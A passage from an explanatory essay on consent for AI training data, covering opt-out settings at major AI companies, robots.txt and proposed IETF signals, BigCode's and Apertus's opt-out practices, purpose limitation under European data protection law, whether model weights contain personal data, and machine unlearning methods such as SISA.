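| How long the company kept data | Until the user deleted the chat, then usually up to 30 days | Up to five years with training on; a 30-day period with it off | 18 months unless the user changed it; up to 72 hours with the switch off | Posts stayed up until the user deleted them |
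| Past data | Applied to new chats; did not undo training | Stopped future training; did not undo training that had started or finished | Applied to future chats; did not undo training | Stopped future training; did not undo past training |
| Separate choices by purpose | No | No | No | No |
| People who were not users | Not covered; separate form to remove personal data from answers | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered; separate form for data from other sources |

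The defaults left users to do most of the work of opting out, even where a company asked for a choice. When Anthropic introduced its new terms, existing Claude users saw a large button to accept them and a smaller switch, already on, that allowed training. Someone who clicked through without reading would have agreed to training. By contrast, CTRL treated an unanswered optional question as a no.

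Some settings had effects that users might not expect. Anthropic applied its new terms to new chats and to old ones that the user reopened. If Ruth had asked one more question in a year-old conversation about her arthritis, the whole conversation could have become training data. At OpenAI, rating an answer could make the conversation available for training even if the user had turned training off. Google tied training to saved history, so people who refused training also lost their record of past chats. If human reviewers had seen a chat, Google could keep it for up to three years, even after the user deleted it.

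Meta's form worked differently because it dealt mainly with posts that people had already published. Meta began training on Europeans' public posts on 27 May 2025, and people who objected before then could keep their existing posts out. Meta did not require a reason and promised to honour every objection, so its form was more generous than the GDPR's conditional right. But it covered only what the objector had posted, so if Ruth's brother had published a photograph of her with a caption about her arthritis, Meta could still have used it.

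None of these controls lets people allow AI training for some purposes and refuse it for others. Ruth could not allow training for medical uses while refusing it for advertising, or help make a chatbot safer without also helping to make it more capable. As with dynamic consent, users can change an AI training setting at any time, but their choices are much less granular than those CTRL offers.

People without accounts had even fewer options. OpenAI let them ask it to remove personal data from ChatGPT's answers, and Meta had a form for requests about information it had obtained from other sources. These procedures could help someone who had already found a problem, such as a chatbot revealing their address. They were of little use to someone who wanted to keep a forum post out of training, because that person would have to know which developers had copied it and contact each of them.

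## Can a person's choice be attached to data in a training corpus?

A biobank can act on Ruth's refusal because it keeps an index that connects her to her sample. An AI developer would need a similar link between a person and the records in its training corpus. Whether it can have one depends mostly on how it got the data.

### Account data, supplied datasets and scraped pages

Account data is already linked to a user. When Ruth talks to a chatbot, the company stores the conversation under her account, so it can check her training setting before copying the conversation into a corpus. Other AI tools work the same way. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train on people's interactions with its Copilot coding assistant unless they opted out, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out*.

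If the company strips account numbers from conversations and deletes the key that matches them to accounts, it can't find Ruth's conversations when she changes her mind. The index also covers only the account holder. If Ruth's brother asks a chatbot about her arthritis, the company files the conversation under his name.

Licensed and donated datasets can have an index too, but often the supplier holds it. Suppose a patients' forum licenses its posts to a developer. The forum knows which member wrote each post and can replace the username with a code. If a member later refuses, the forum tells the developer which codes identify the posts to remove. Biobanks deal with outside researchers in much the same way. The arrangement works if the contract requires removal and the codes stay attached to the posts through the developer's processing.

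Scraped web data generally has no such index, and a crawler's copy of a page doesn't reliably show who wrote it or whom it describes. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) use the term "secondary stakeholders" for people who influence AI systems without any direct relationship to them. Drawing on 12 interviews with researchers, developers, activists and data workers, they argue that people must be informed before they can consent, and that developers have little opportunity to inform people they never deal with. Even if a developer reached Ruth, it would still have to work out which pages her answer applied to.

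### One person across the web

Suppose Ruth's full name is Ruth Palmer, and she asks a developer to leave her out of its corpus. She appears in three places:

- She writes a blog about arthritis and signs it "Ruthie P".
- A friend has posted a photograph of her with the caption "Ruth's first walk since the new knee".
- A local newspaper has reported on a charity walk and mentioned "Ruth Palmer, 62", and her illness.

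There are also copies. Another site has reposted the blog, someone has shared the photograph without its caption, and a news site has republished the story.

The blog is the easiest to deal with. Ruth can give the developer its address and prove that she controls it, for example by publishing a code the developer sends her. But she may not know about the reposted version.

A search for "Ruth Palmer" would find the news story and its copy, but not the blog or the caption. It would also find pages about other people with that name. Suppose 1,000 pages in the corpus contain the name, 40 of which are about her, and another 60 describe her without using her full name. If the developer removed every page with the name, the developer would delete 960 pages about other people and miss 60 of the 100 about her.

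The developer could identify Ruth's data more reliably if it knew more about her. Her age, town and diagnosis would separate her news story from pages about her namesakes. Her friends' names might help software recognise the caption, and finding the photograph without a caption would probably take a scan of her face. To opt out thoroughly, Ruth would have to give the developer a detailed profile of herself, including the health data she wanted to keep from it. The software would also have to identify the other Ruth Palmers to rule them out. Doing this for everyone would produce an index of the web by person, which could harm people's privacy more than the training they were trying to refuse.

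Developers who want to protect privacy usually remove identifiers, but this can make later refusals harder to carry out. BigCode, the open research project that lets programmers remove their code from its dataset, replaced usernames in online discussions with labels such as "username_1" when it prepared data for its StarCoder2 models, according to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024). As a result, no one can easily tell who wrote a comment, even to find and delete a particular person's comments. A developer can reduce this problem by applying refusals before removing names and by keeping the original data under tighter control for later requests.

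Copies are easier to find than people, because software can compare one text with another. BigCode breaks each file into short overlapping sequences and estimates how many of them two files share:

similarity = sequences found in both files ÷ sequences found in either file

The software treats files that score about 0.7 or more as near-duplicates and keeps one of them. A developer could use the same method to extend a refusal from an original to its copies. If Ruth's blog post has 200 different sequences, and the reposted version has all of these plus 50 of its own, the similarity is 200 ÷ 250, or 0.8, and the software finds the copy. But if the news story has 600 sequences and shares 30 with her post because it quotes what she wrote about her diagnosis, the similarity is 30 ÷ 770, or about 0.04, and the software treats the two as unrelated.

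### What other people post

Even if the developer could find every page about Ruth, it is not obvious that her refusal should cover all of them. Her friend wrote the caption and may be happy for a model to learn from it. The newspaper has an interest in its story, and if people could withdraw every page that mentioned them, politicians could remove critical reporting from the training data.

Genetic research has a similar problem. Full siblings share about half of their DNA on average, so a sample from Ruth's brother contains information about her own risk of inherited disease. If she withdraws from a biobank, the biobank normally keeps his sample, because he consented to its use and her choice covers only what she contributed.

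Online posts can expose Ruth more directly than her brother's DNA, which mostly gives probabilities about her, whereas a caption can state her diagnosis. The biobank also removes names and decides which researchers may use his sample. Relatives who never joined the study had no choice to make, so they rely on the biobank's rules for protection. The closest equivalent for a training corpus is to remove identifying details from everyone's text without waiting for requests.

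This kind of filtering often misses third parties. In the StarCoder2 data, BigCode masked the usernames of people who took part in a discussion, but not those of people the participants mentioned. A separate program looked for names, email addresses and passwords in the discussions, but BigCode didn't run it on Wikipedia, which contains many biographies. Removing a name also does little to protect someone whose neighbours could recognise them from the rest of the text.

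In *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, Kane (2026) gives the example of someone who turns off location sharing in a social media app but leaves it on for ordering taxis, and notes that companies can use one source to fill the gaps in another. Ruth's blog, her friend's photograph and the news story overlap in a similar way, so if she removes one, a model can still learn about her from the others.

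### What web signals attach to

The main opt-out signal on the web is robots.txt, a text file that a website's operator publishes to tell crawlers which parts of the site to avoid. The file can name a crawler and a folder, but it has no way to name a person. Whoever runs the site decides what it contains, so Ruth has little control over most of the pages about her:

| Page | Who can set the signal | What Ruth can do |
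|---|---|---|
| Her blog | Ruth, if her blogging service lets her; otherwise the service | Change the setting or move the blog |
| Her friend's photograph | The photo-sharing site | Ask her friend to take it down |
| The news story | The newspaper | Ask the newspaper to remove her name |
| The copies | Each site that holds one | Find each site and ask |

The site's owner may not have made a choice either, because many opt-outs come from website companies' defaults. Lawenda found that the share depends on how researchers choose the sites. On a list of Slovak sites taken from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, company defaults accounted for 71% of opt-outs. In a sample from the national domain registry, they accounted for 30%, and files specific to individual sites accounted for 47%. The registry figures are probably more accurate, because sites that block Common Crawl's crawler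 rarely appear on its list. Site owners may therefore have chosen more of the opt-outs than the first figure suggests, but an opt-out still doesn't show what the people described on the site want.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on a more precise signal. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) is a draft that lets a "declaring party" allow or disallow two uses of an "asset" (a digital file or stream of data). The two uses are training generative AI models and search. If nobody has stated a preference, the preference is "unknown", and each developer chooses how to treat it.

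A signal attached to a file could follow the file more closely than one attached to a website. The draft also lets several parties state preferences about the same file, and the most restrictive one normally applies. In principle, Ruth could be one of those parties and disallow training on the news story. But the newspaper controls the file and the server, so she would need its cooperation or a separate system that developers agreed to check, and the draft provides neither. It warns that a preference in robots.txt shows only which server it came from, not whose wishes it represents.

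Under the draft, developers are free to ignore the signal, although the law in some places may require them to follow it. IETF notes from March 2026 record that the working group had failed to reach consensus and was dropping contentious terms to settle a basic version first. The August draft still lacked consensus. Regulators can give such signals more force, but the EDPB's advice that developers leave out websites that clearly oppose scraping still protects Ruth only where the website objects.

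### The Stack: an opt-out that works by username

Scraped data can sometimes be indexed by username, as in BigCode's dataset, The Stack. BigCode copied public code from GitHub, where each repository's web address includes its owner's username. Programmers can type their username into a tool called "Am I in The Stack?" to see which of their repositories the dataset contains.

To opt out, the programmer sends a request while logged in to GitHub. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* explains that BigCode can validate the request automatically by checking that the sender's username matches the owner's. The programmer doesn't have to supply a passport or a date of birth, because GitHub has already tied the code to an account. BigCode then leaves the code out of the next version.

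The choices have become more granular. When *The Stack* (2022) introduced the removal process, a request covered all public repositories under a username. Owners can now choose particular repositories and also request the removal of discussions and records of code changes, according to *Datasets*, BigCode's guide to the process.

Few people have used the tool:

| Model | Who had opted out before training | What BigCode removed |
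|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 9 people | 138 repositories |
| StarCoder | 44 people | Their repositories (total not given) |
| StarCoder2 | 91 users and organisations | 1,561 repositories, containing 22,066 files |

*SantaCoder* (2023) reports that the first nine people to opt out had 299 repositories between them, but 161 of these were already missing from the dataset because they lacked a suitable licence. For StarCoder2, opt-out removals equalled about one file for every 30,000 of the 654 million that BigCode had scanned for malware.

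Some programmers may have been content to stay in. BigCode held interviews and workshops with 50 people, mostly from North America and Europe. None of those interviewed wanted to opt out, although they liked having the tool. But BigCode announced the StarCoder2 deadline on the social network X, where many programmers would not have seen it, so low use is weak evidence of agreement, as it was in Mackenzie's Mission.

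The username index records who owns a repository, but the owner may not have written the code, and comments in the code may mention other people. Open-source licences often allow people to copy code into their own repositories, and *StarCoder* (2023) acknowledges that such copies are hard to remove when the original owner opts out. In the forum thread *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, someone who had written code for NixOS, a free operating system, objected to its inclusion but couldn't submit a request on behalf of the organisation that owned the repositories.

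StarCoder2 was also trained on sources other than GitHub code. BigCode did not apply opt-outs to its copies of Wikipedia, programming manuals or Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, so a programmer who had removed all their repositories could still have contributed to the model through their Stack Exchange answers.

### Apertus: opt-outs applied to old crawls

The Swiss language model Apertus applies opt-outs to a much broader corpus. The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL lead the project with Switzerland's national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (2025) reports that they trained the first version on 15 trillion tokens, mostly from public web pages.

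The Apertus team applies opt-outs retroactively. If a website uses robots.txt to block AI crawlers this year, the team also removes pages that crawlers copied from it in earlier years. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team kept this rule for a new version that also processes images and sound. The rule makes robots.txt work more like withdrawal from a biobank because it applies to data already stored, whereas most opt-out signals on the web apply only to future crawling.

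The rule depends on knowing where each item came from. One of the new sources, MINT-1T, is a collection of web pages with text and images, and part of it preserves the pages' addresses. Xu and colleagues considered two ways to filter it. Removing only the sites on their exclusion list would lose about 2% of the material, while keeping only the sites that appeared in their database of robots.txt files would lose about 96%. Here too, the treatment of sites missing from the database affected the result far more than the refusals did. They chose the exclusion list, so most of what they kept came from sites whose instructions the database did not contain.

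Other image collections did not include the original page's address, only that of a hosting service or the name of another dataset. Xu and colleagues recorded that they could not apply website opt-outs to these collections. They did not treat the hosting service as the owner because it only stores pictures for many other sites. If Ruth's friend had opted her website out, a picture from it could still have entered the corpus through one of these collections.

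The team also removes personally identifiable information from text, whether or not anyone has asked. For images and audio, it mostly relies on the filtering that the datasets' publishers had already done. The training software skips a random selection of tokens when it adjusts the model, about 2% in the first version, to make it harder for the model to memorise whole passages.

These measures would give Ruth some protection without requiring her to do anything. But websites still control the opt-outs. If the local newspaper allows crawlers, its story about her can stay in the corpus, perhaps with some details removed, even if she would have wanted it left out.

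### How a suppression list would work

Deleting Ruth's blog from a corpus once is not enough, because the next crawl may collect it again. The developer also needs a suppression list, a record of what to leave out in future. BigCode keeps one: it stores each validated request, with pointers to the code, so that the code doesn't return in a later version. Apertus's list of excluded websites serves the same purpose. A developer could run a list for individuals as follows:

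1. Ruth submits the addresses, usernames or passages she wants left out, and proves that the accounts or pages are hers.
2. The developer stores as little as it needs to recognise them. For a username, this could be a scrambled code that software can compare with other scrambled usernames.
3. Before each training run, software checks the whole corpus against the list, including data from earlier crawls. It removes exact matches and close copies, and passes uncertain cases to a member of staff.
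4. The developer fixes the contents of the corpus, records which version of the list it used and starts training.

Requests that arrive after the last step would usually have to wait. Xu and colleagues fixed their list of datasets before each stage of training because changing it partway through would have made the software repeat some documents and skip others. Each run therefore needs a deadline for requests, and people need to hear about it in time to make one.

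Such a list could cover Ruth's blog, the reposted version and any forum posts whose usernames the developer had kept. It would work less well for the caption and the news story. She could submit their addresses, but the developer would have to weigh her request against the interests of the people who published them, and might remove only her name.

A suppression list also has to be applied regularly. BigCode planned to update The Stack about every three months. According to BigCode's *Dataset Card for The Stack*, version 1.2 left out code whose owners had opted out by 9 February 2023, and version 1.3 left out code whose owners had asked before 29 July 2026. BigCode released a separate second edition in between, but code whose owner opted out in March 2023 would have stayed in the first edition for more than three years.

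Copies that other people already hold are harder to deal with. By May 2023, The Stack had been downloaded 50,200 times. Its terms require users to switch to the newest permitted version and to impose the same terms on anyone they share it with. BigCode emails users when that version changes, but it has to trust them to act. It asks them for only a username and an email address, and even institutions that UK Biobank had approved often failed to confirm deletion.

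The training set of The Stack's third edition, from 2026, covers 173 million repositories, and its maintainers promise to remove opted-out code before each update. Someone else has already uploaded a copy to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, and repeated the promise on the copy's page. But an update to the original changes this copy only if the uploader replaces the files. The maintainers also offer a fuller version with 224 million repositories, and its Hugging Face page, *stack-v3-full*, makes users responsible for removing personal information from whatever they take.

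Sharing the suppression list would help developers who want to comply. Common Crawl (2025) began publishing all the legal opt-out requests it had received from publishers, because many users of its archive didn't know about them. This works for publishers, who have no reason to hide their names, but a public list of people who wanted their health data kept out of AI training would reveal something private about everyone on it. Developers would need a way to check a corpus against the list without being able to read the list.

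## Can permission be limited by purpose when a model has no fixed purpose?

A suppression list can keep Ruth's data out of training altogether, but many people would accept some uses and refuse others. A biobank can follow such preferences because every project has a stated aim, which the custodian can compare with the permission codes on Ruth's record.

A general-purpose model has no single aim to compare. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Position* (2025), defines such a model partly by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Training blends everyone's data into one set of weights. The model uses those same weights to summarize a medical paper or write an advertisement, so an engineer can't switch off Ruth's contribution for the advertisement alone.

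A model's developer often doesn't choose its later uses. *Generative AI second call for evidence*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of one language model behind separate tools for generating ideas, answering customer emails and drafting contracts. Another company may decide how to use the model only after it exists. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can adapt a copy for a new purpose, and the developer can't recall that copy.

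### Three people and one model

Suppose a developer has health records from three people. Ruth allows only medical research, whoever carries it out. Omar allows any non-commercial use, and Lena allows any use.

| Possible use | Ruth | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university studies how arthritis progresses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A drug company looks for an arthritis treatment | Yes | No | Yes |
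| A charity builds a free language course | No | Yes | Yes |
| A company builds an advertising tool | No | No | Yes |

A biobank would prepare a different file for each row. A developer training a single model has to decide whose data to include before it knows which rows will matter. It can do one of the following:

- train on Lena's data alone and offer the model for any purpose;
- train on all three people's data, offer the model for any purpose and breach Ruth's and Omar's terms;
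- train on all three people's data and restrict the model to non-commercial medical research, the only use they all accept.

It could also leave out only Omar's data and allow all medical research, including commercial work. Adding a person's data can narrow the permitted uses but not widen them, unless the model has separate parts for data under different permissions.

Among thousands of participants, there may be no use that everyone accepts. If one participant allows only cancer research and another only diabetes research, no project satisfies both. Leaving out everyone who sets a limit would also exclude much of the data, since most people who answered the detailed questions in Mackenzie's Mission did not accept every option.

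The developer might reply that Ruth agreed to the training, and that someone who later uses the weights is not using her record. This argument is more convincing if the model has memorised nothing about her. But Ruth set a condition on what her data would help to build, and she didn't agree to help build an advertising tool.

### Brain foundation models

Neuroscientists already face this problem. Brain foundation models are general-purpose models that learn from recordings of brain activity, such as EEG, which measures electrical signals through sensors on the scalp, and fMRI, which tracks blood flow. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) examines where these recordings come from and what the people recorded agreed to.

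Older models needed labelled data. For a seizure detector, experts marked each stretch of a recording as "seizure" or "non-seizure", and the result was useful mainly for detecting seizures. Hanley and colleagues call this a "structural protection", because it kept later uses close to what patients could foresee, even when their consent was broad.

Brain foundation models don't need these labels. The training software hides part of a recording, and the model predicts the missing part from what comes before and after. It can therefore learn from almost any recording, and developers can adapt it to a new task with very little extra data. A model called BrainWave trained on more than 40,000 hours of recordings, compared with about 80 hours for a traditional epilepsy detector. It then needed only five examples to detect early Alzheimer's disease accurately.

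Much of the data comes from public research archives. One archive, from Temple University Hospital in the United States, includes seizure recordings collected from over 14,000 patients in the early 2000s. Several leading brain models were trained on it. Emotiv, a consumer wellness and neuromarketing company, combined it with its own data.

A single model may be trained on recordings from an ethics-approved study, a hospital archive and a consumer headband whose users accepted its terms of service. Some datasets come with rules against re-identifying people or malicious use, while others allow almost any future health research, and sometimes commercial use. US health privacy law and research ethics rules generally stop applying once an institution has removed identifying details and released the data publicly.

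Hanley and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which researchers publish a model they built to help with diagnosis, and a surveillance firm downloads it and turns it into a product that tracks employees' stress and attention. Hanley and colleagues consider this technically straightforward. Neither the patients nor the researchers would have chosen this use.

Their interim advice for new recordings is to tell participants plainly that developers may train general-purpose models on the data, and that others may adapt those models for unknown, commercial or non-clinical uses. For older recordings, developers should check the original terms. If those terms were not written with this kind of training in mind, they should avoid the data unless they have further authorisation or a strong justification. When developers combine datasets with different consents, they should follow the strictest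 terms.

This is a sensible stopgap, but following the strictest terms means restricting the model to uses that Ruth, Omar and Lena all accept. One dataset limited to therapeutic research would restrict the whole model, so developers would have a reason to leave that dataset out. The clearer consent form is more honest but not more granular, since a participant can only accept a range of unknown uses or refuse them all.

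### The dispute over purpose limitation

The purpose limitation rule in European data protection law requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars them from later using it in ways incompatible with those purposes. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), this is one of the principles most often in tension with AI training, because developers build datasets for purposes that nobody specified when the data was first collected.

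Critics wanted to drop purpose limitation long before chatbots became common. In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, Biega and Finck (2021) quote Mayer-Schönberger and Padova, who argued that large datasets reach their potential only if organisations reuse them "for different purposes over and over again". They also quote Moerel and Prins, who thought that the principle would have to be abandoned. Biega and Finck accept that reuse can bring benefits, such as when recordings from voice-operated devices help predict health problems. EU lawmakers kept the principle in the GDPR, a decision that *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) describes as a political choice in favour of privacy.

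Biega and Finck defend that choice. Stored data can leak, and companies can infer things from it that people never disclosed, such as their political views. Limiting its use reduces these risks and helps keep a balance of power between individuals and companies. They also point to evidence that search and recommendation systems gain less and less from each extra piece of data. This last argument is weaker for general-purpose models. Hanley and colleagues report that brain models were still improving as their training data grew, and that more varied data helped too.

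Biega and Finck also find a weakness in the rule, since a company can meet the duty to specify a purpose through "skilled legal drafting". "Improving user experience" is too vague, but "provide personalized video recommendations" would very likely pass. The ban on incompatible uses is a stronger constraint. For example, a shop that collects an address for billing can't use it to recommend products by location. But the law treats scientific research, which can include privately funded research, as compatible with the original purpose. A company can also ask people to consent to a new purpose.

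Regulators have adapted purpose limitation to general-purpose models. *AI system development* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority (CNIL), rejects "the development and improvement of an AI system" as too broad a purpose. A developer should instead name the type of system and the functions it could technically perform. The CNIL also recommends stating which functions the developer has excluded and whether it will publish the model.

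The ICO treats building a model and building an application on it as separate purposes, and expects a clear explanation of each. According to Simmons & Simmons' *ICO Consultation on Generative AI and Data Protection*, developers told the ICO that purposes are hard to specify when a model's uses are open-ended, while civil society groups thought "developing a model" was too broad a purpose. The ICO kept its position.

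Under the French approach, a developer could probably describe its purpose as developing a language model that summarises, translates and writes computer code. Ruth would learn what the model can do, but not whether it will help a hospital or an advertiser. She would also have no way to choose between the two.

Bhatti (2024), writing for the think tank Center for Data Innovation in *Comments to the ICO on Generative AI*, argues that the ICO should not apply purpose limitation to general-purpose models, because their uses are unknown by definition, but should apply it to organisations that fine-tune a model for deployment. The advantage is that the rule would apply where a definite purpose exists. By then, however, Ruth's data has already shaped the weights, and the organisation fine-tuning the model may have no record of her terms.

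In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) propose applying purpose limitation to the model itself. In their example, psychiatric patients donate voice recordings so that a hospital can train a model to detect conditions such as depression. An insurance company then obtains the model and runs it on recordings of applicants' phone calls. If the model contains no personal data about the patients, the GDPR doesn't restrict the transfer. The GDPR covers the insurer's use of the model on applicants, but applicants may have to consent to get insurance.

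Under the proposal, developers could train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. This limit would also bind anyone who obtained a copy of the model. Developers would have to assess possible misuse in advance and register models with high-risk secondary uses. A regulator could then refuse open publication and require hosted access, in which the developer keeps the weights.

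This would prevent a harm that individual choices can't. If one patient among thousands withdraws because she objects to insurers using the model, it will probably detect depression almost as well without her data. Restricting the model's use would protect insurance applicants, who never gave it any data. However, the proposal suits a hospital's model better than a chatbot trained on the web. Ruth wrote her forum post to ask for advice, and someone else wrote one to sell a bicycle, so the posts share no purpose that could define what the chatbot may be used for.

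### What heart patients wanted to control

A limit is also more useful if it covers something people want to control. Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention*, studied this with heart patients who track their own health. They held a workshop with five experts, then built two versions of a smartphone consent form. Seven patients aged 55 to 74 tried both, in varying order.

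The simpler version put recipients and purposes on one screen. The detailed version used several screens and let patients decide which recipients could have each type of data. Pakianathan and colleagues found no significant difference between the two in usability, workload, sense of control or willingness to share. The average score for control was higher for the simpler version (5.62 against 4.86 on a seven-point scale), yet most patients said they preferred the detailed one, while noting that it took more time.

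With only seven patients, the study could easily have missed a real difference. All were already willing to share data, so they may also have been more comfortable with the forms than other patients would be. The interviews are more informative. Patients trusted researchers and healthcare staff and were happy to make quick choices about sharing data with them, but wanted finer control over sharing with insurers and policymakers. One called health data a "gold mine for insurance". The form did not offer sharing with insurers, so the study can't show what patients would have chosen.

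The patients cared little about how long an organisation kept their data, although the experts had wanted people to be able to see and adjust the retention period. The patients were unsure how developers used their data to train AI, and several wanted the form to disclose AI use at the start. They would probably see AI training as a separate choice, even within research they supported.

### Limits that a developer could enforce

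Developers can't foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model, but they can control what goes into it and how they release it. Some of these limits match the distinctions people make better than others:

| Limit | How to enforce it | Match with people's known concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Type of data | Filter the corpus before training | Good: heart patients' trust varied with the type of data |
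| Developer | Supply data only to approved organisations | Good, if the developer also controls who uses the model |
| Training stage | Keep data out of pretraining and use it only for fine-tuning | No direct evidence that people care |
| Specialised or general model | Supply data only for a model with a stated field | Fairly good: close to "medical research only" |
| Open or closed release | Keep the weights private and approve users | Indirect: helps to keep the model from recipients people distrust |

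A limit on data type is the easiest to check, because the developer can apply it before training starts. It works well for EEG files, which are easy to recognise, but less well for chatbot conversations, where Ruth might mention her medication while asking about a holiday. A permitted type of data may also reveal something the person wanted to keep private. For example, a recording from a meditation headband can show signs of illness.

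People are more reluctant to share data with companies, and restricting which organisations may train a model reflects this. But a company could build a product on a model that a university trained and published, so the university would also need to restrict the model's users. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes how developers ban certain uses in their terms of service or licences, which makes the bans legally binding. Enforcement is uneven, however. The ICO says in its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024) that developers must show that people actually follow these terms.

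Few people probably have a view on pretraining or fine-tuning, but the distinction could make their other choices easier to enforce. Data used in pretraining affects every later version of a model, while fine-tuning can change one copy for one job. If Ruth allows only medical research, a developer could leave her records out of the general model and use them to fine-tune a separate medical copy. The developer would also have to avoid training the general model on that copy's answers.

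A specialised model is the closest equivalent to the named project that a biobank approves. Ruth can understand what a model for predicting joint damage is meant to do and decide whether to contribute her data. But a stated purpose doesn't prevent misuse, as the example of the insurer and the depression model shows, so a specialised model usually needs a closed release as well.

Most limits on how data or a model may be used fail once it is released openly. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) argues that researchers can't lawfully publish personal data as open data without consent, because anyone could then use it for any purpose. The same reasoning would apply to open weights if people could extract personal data from them. Even if they couldn't, someone who doesn't want insurers to benefit from their data has a reason to refuse open release.

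The developer of a closed model can check who its users are and block those who break the rules. Hanley and colleagues recommend controlled access when a model's risks are unclear, even though this may prevent some beneficial uses. A user can still lie about a project, and the developer may not notice.

Developers could combine these limits to approximate what each person wants. Ruth's records could go into a specialised medical model with closed weights, available only to approved researchers. Omar's could go into a hosted model for non-commercial users, and Lena's into a general model with open weights. These rules would sometimes be too strict. For example, Ruth's records couldn't improve a general model even if medical researchers used it every day.

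## Can a trained model honour a withdrawal?

Suppose Ruth lets a developer train a model on her chatbot conversations, then withdraws her consent a year later. The developer can delete its copies and add her to a suppression list, but neither step changes the model it has already trained. Whether the law also requires the developer to change the model depends largely on whether the weights contain personal data about her.

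### Do weights contain personal data?

Memorisation is the main evidence that a model's weights can contain personal data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, even though each came from only one document in the corpus. Later research found that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in the training data. If ten other sites had copied a post by Ruth, a model would be more likely to reproduce it.

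In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that language models contain no personal data. Their weights record statistical relationships between fragments of words, and in the commissioner's view these do not identify anyone. Ruth could therefore ask a chatbot's provider to correct or delete an answer about her, but her rights would not extend to the model that produced it.

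The EDPB disagreed that December in Opinion 28/2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and told regulators to check whether someone could extract personal data from each model's weights and whether a user could obtain it through queries, even by accident. A model is anonymous only if both risks are insignificant, considering all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. Assessing each model fits the evidence better than a general rule, because memorisation varies between models and between documents. But Ruth could not easily run such tests herself, and failing to get her data out of a model would not prove that the data wasn't there.

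In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered people's comments that an EU agency had given to a consultancy under code numbers instead of names. The court held that such data can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether the holder has realistic means of identifying the people. A model's weights might therefore be personal data for a developer that still has the training corpus, but not for every company that downloads the model.

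Two copyright judgments from November 2025 addressed the similar question of whether a model's weights contain copies of works. A Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics, because simple prompts produced them almost word for word. The High Court in London ruled that the weights of Stability AI's image generator were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the weights did not store the photographs. Only the Munich court had found that the model memorised the works in dispute, so the rulings conflict less than they seem to. Neither decides what counts as personal data, but if data protection courts reasoned in the same way, evidence that the model reproduced Ruth's data would make her case much stronger.

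### Exact and approximate unlearning

The surest way to remove the influence of Ruth's data is to delete it and train a new model from scratch. For a large model, this means repeating a long and expensive process for one person. Machine unlearning aims for the same result more quickly and cheaply.

Researchers can't check whether unlearning worked just by comparing two sets of weights, because training involves chance. It usually starts from random numbers and takes documents in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) therefore defines success by the whole range of models that training might produce. Unlearning Ruth's data is exact if training with it and then unlearning it produces each possible model with the same probability as training without it.

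Approximate unlearning allows some difference between the two. Its strictest form, certified unlearning, limits the difference with two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). He, Yang and Chang (2025), in *Beyond Uniform Deletion*, give the condition, which must hold for any group of possible models:

probability of an unlearned model in the group ≤ e^ε × probability of a retrained model in the group + δ

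The same must be true with "unlearned" and "retrained" swapped. Suppose ε is 0.1 and δ is close to zero. If 20% of retrained models would give a certain answer about Ruth, between about 18% and 22% of unlearned models would give it. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning is exact.

Many certified methods estimate how the deleted data affected the weights, reverse that effect, and add random noise to hide the remaining error. One standard calculation uses a table with an entry for every pair of weights, so a model with a billion weights would need a billion billion entries. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) adds that many certified methods rely on mathematical assumptions that neural networks don't meet. Newer methods avoid some of these assumptions, but their noise can noticeably harm a large model.

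Other approximate methods offer no certificate. In *Learning to Unlearn*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict the weights that retraining would produce. Its results were about as accurate as those from retraining, but the method is meant mainly for models with relatively few weights that are trained on very large datasets. For language models, developers usually adjust the weights and then test whether the data still appears. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues consider such tests too weak to satisfy the right to erasure.

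They also argue that the law doesn't require a developer to remove all of a person's influence from a model, because anonymising her data is enough. In their method, the developer first trains a model on a protected version of the data, made, for example, by shuffling identifying details such as age and postcode among similar people. This limits an intruder's chance of linking a record to the right person to a set maximum. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the original data. If Ruth withdraws, the developer goes back to the protected model and repeats the fine-tuning without her data.

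Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues tested this on tables and images. The method could help someone worried about exposure if its protection is strong enough, but it would not satisfy someone who objects to the training itself, because the model would still have been trained on a disguised version of her record.

### SISA: retraining part of a model

*Machine Unlearning* also proposed the best-known exact method, SISA, which stands for "sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated". It works as follows:

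1. The developer divides the corpus at random into equal parts called shards, say 20, and trains a separate model on each. The models exchange nothing during training.
2. It divides each shard into slices. It trains the shard's model on the first slice and saves the weights as a checkpoint. It then trains on the first two slices together, saves another checkpoint, and continues until it has added every slice.
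3. When someone uses the system, all 20 models give an answer, and the software takes a vote or averages their predictions.
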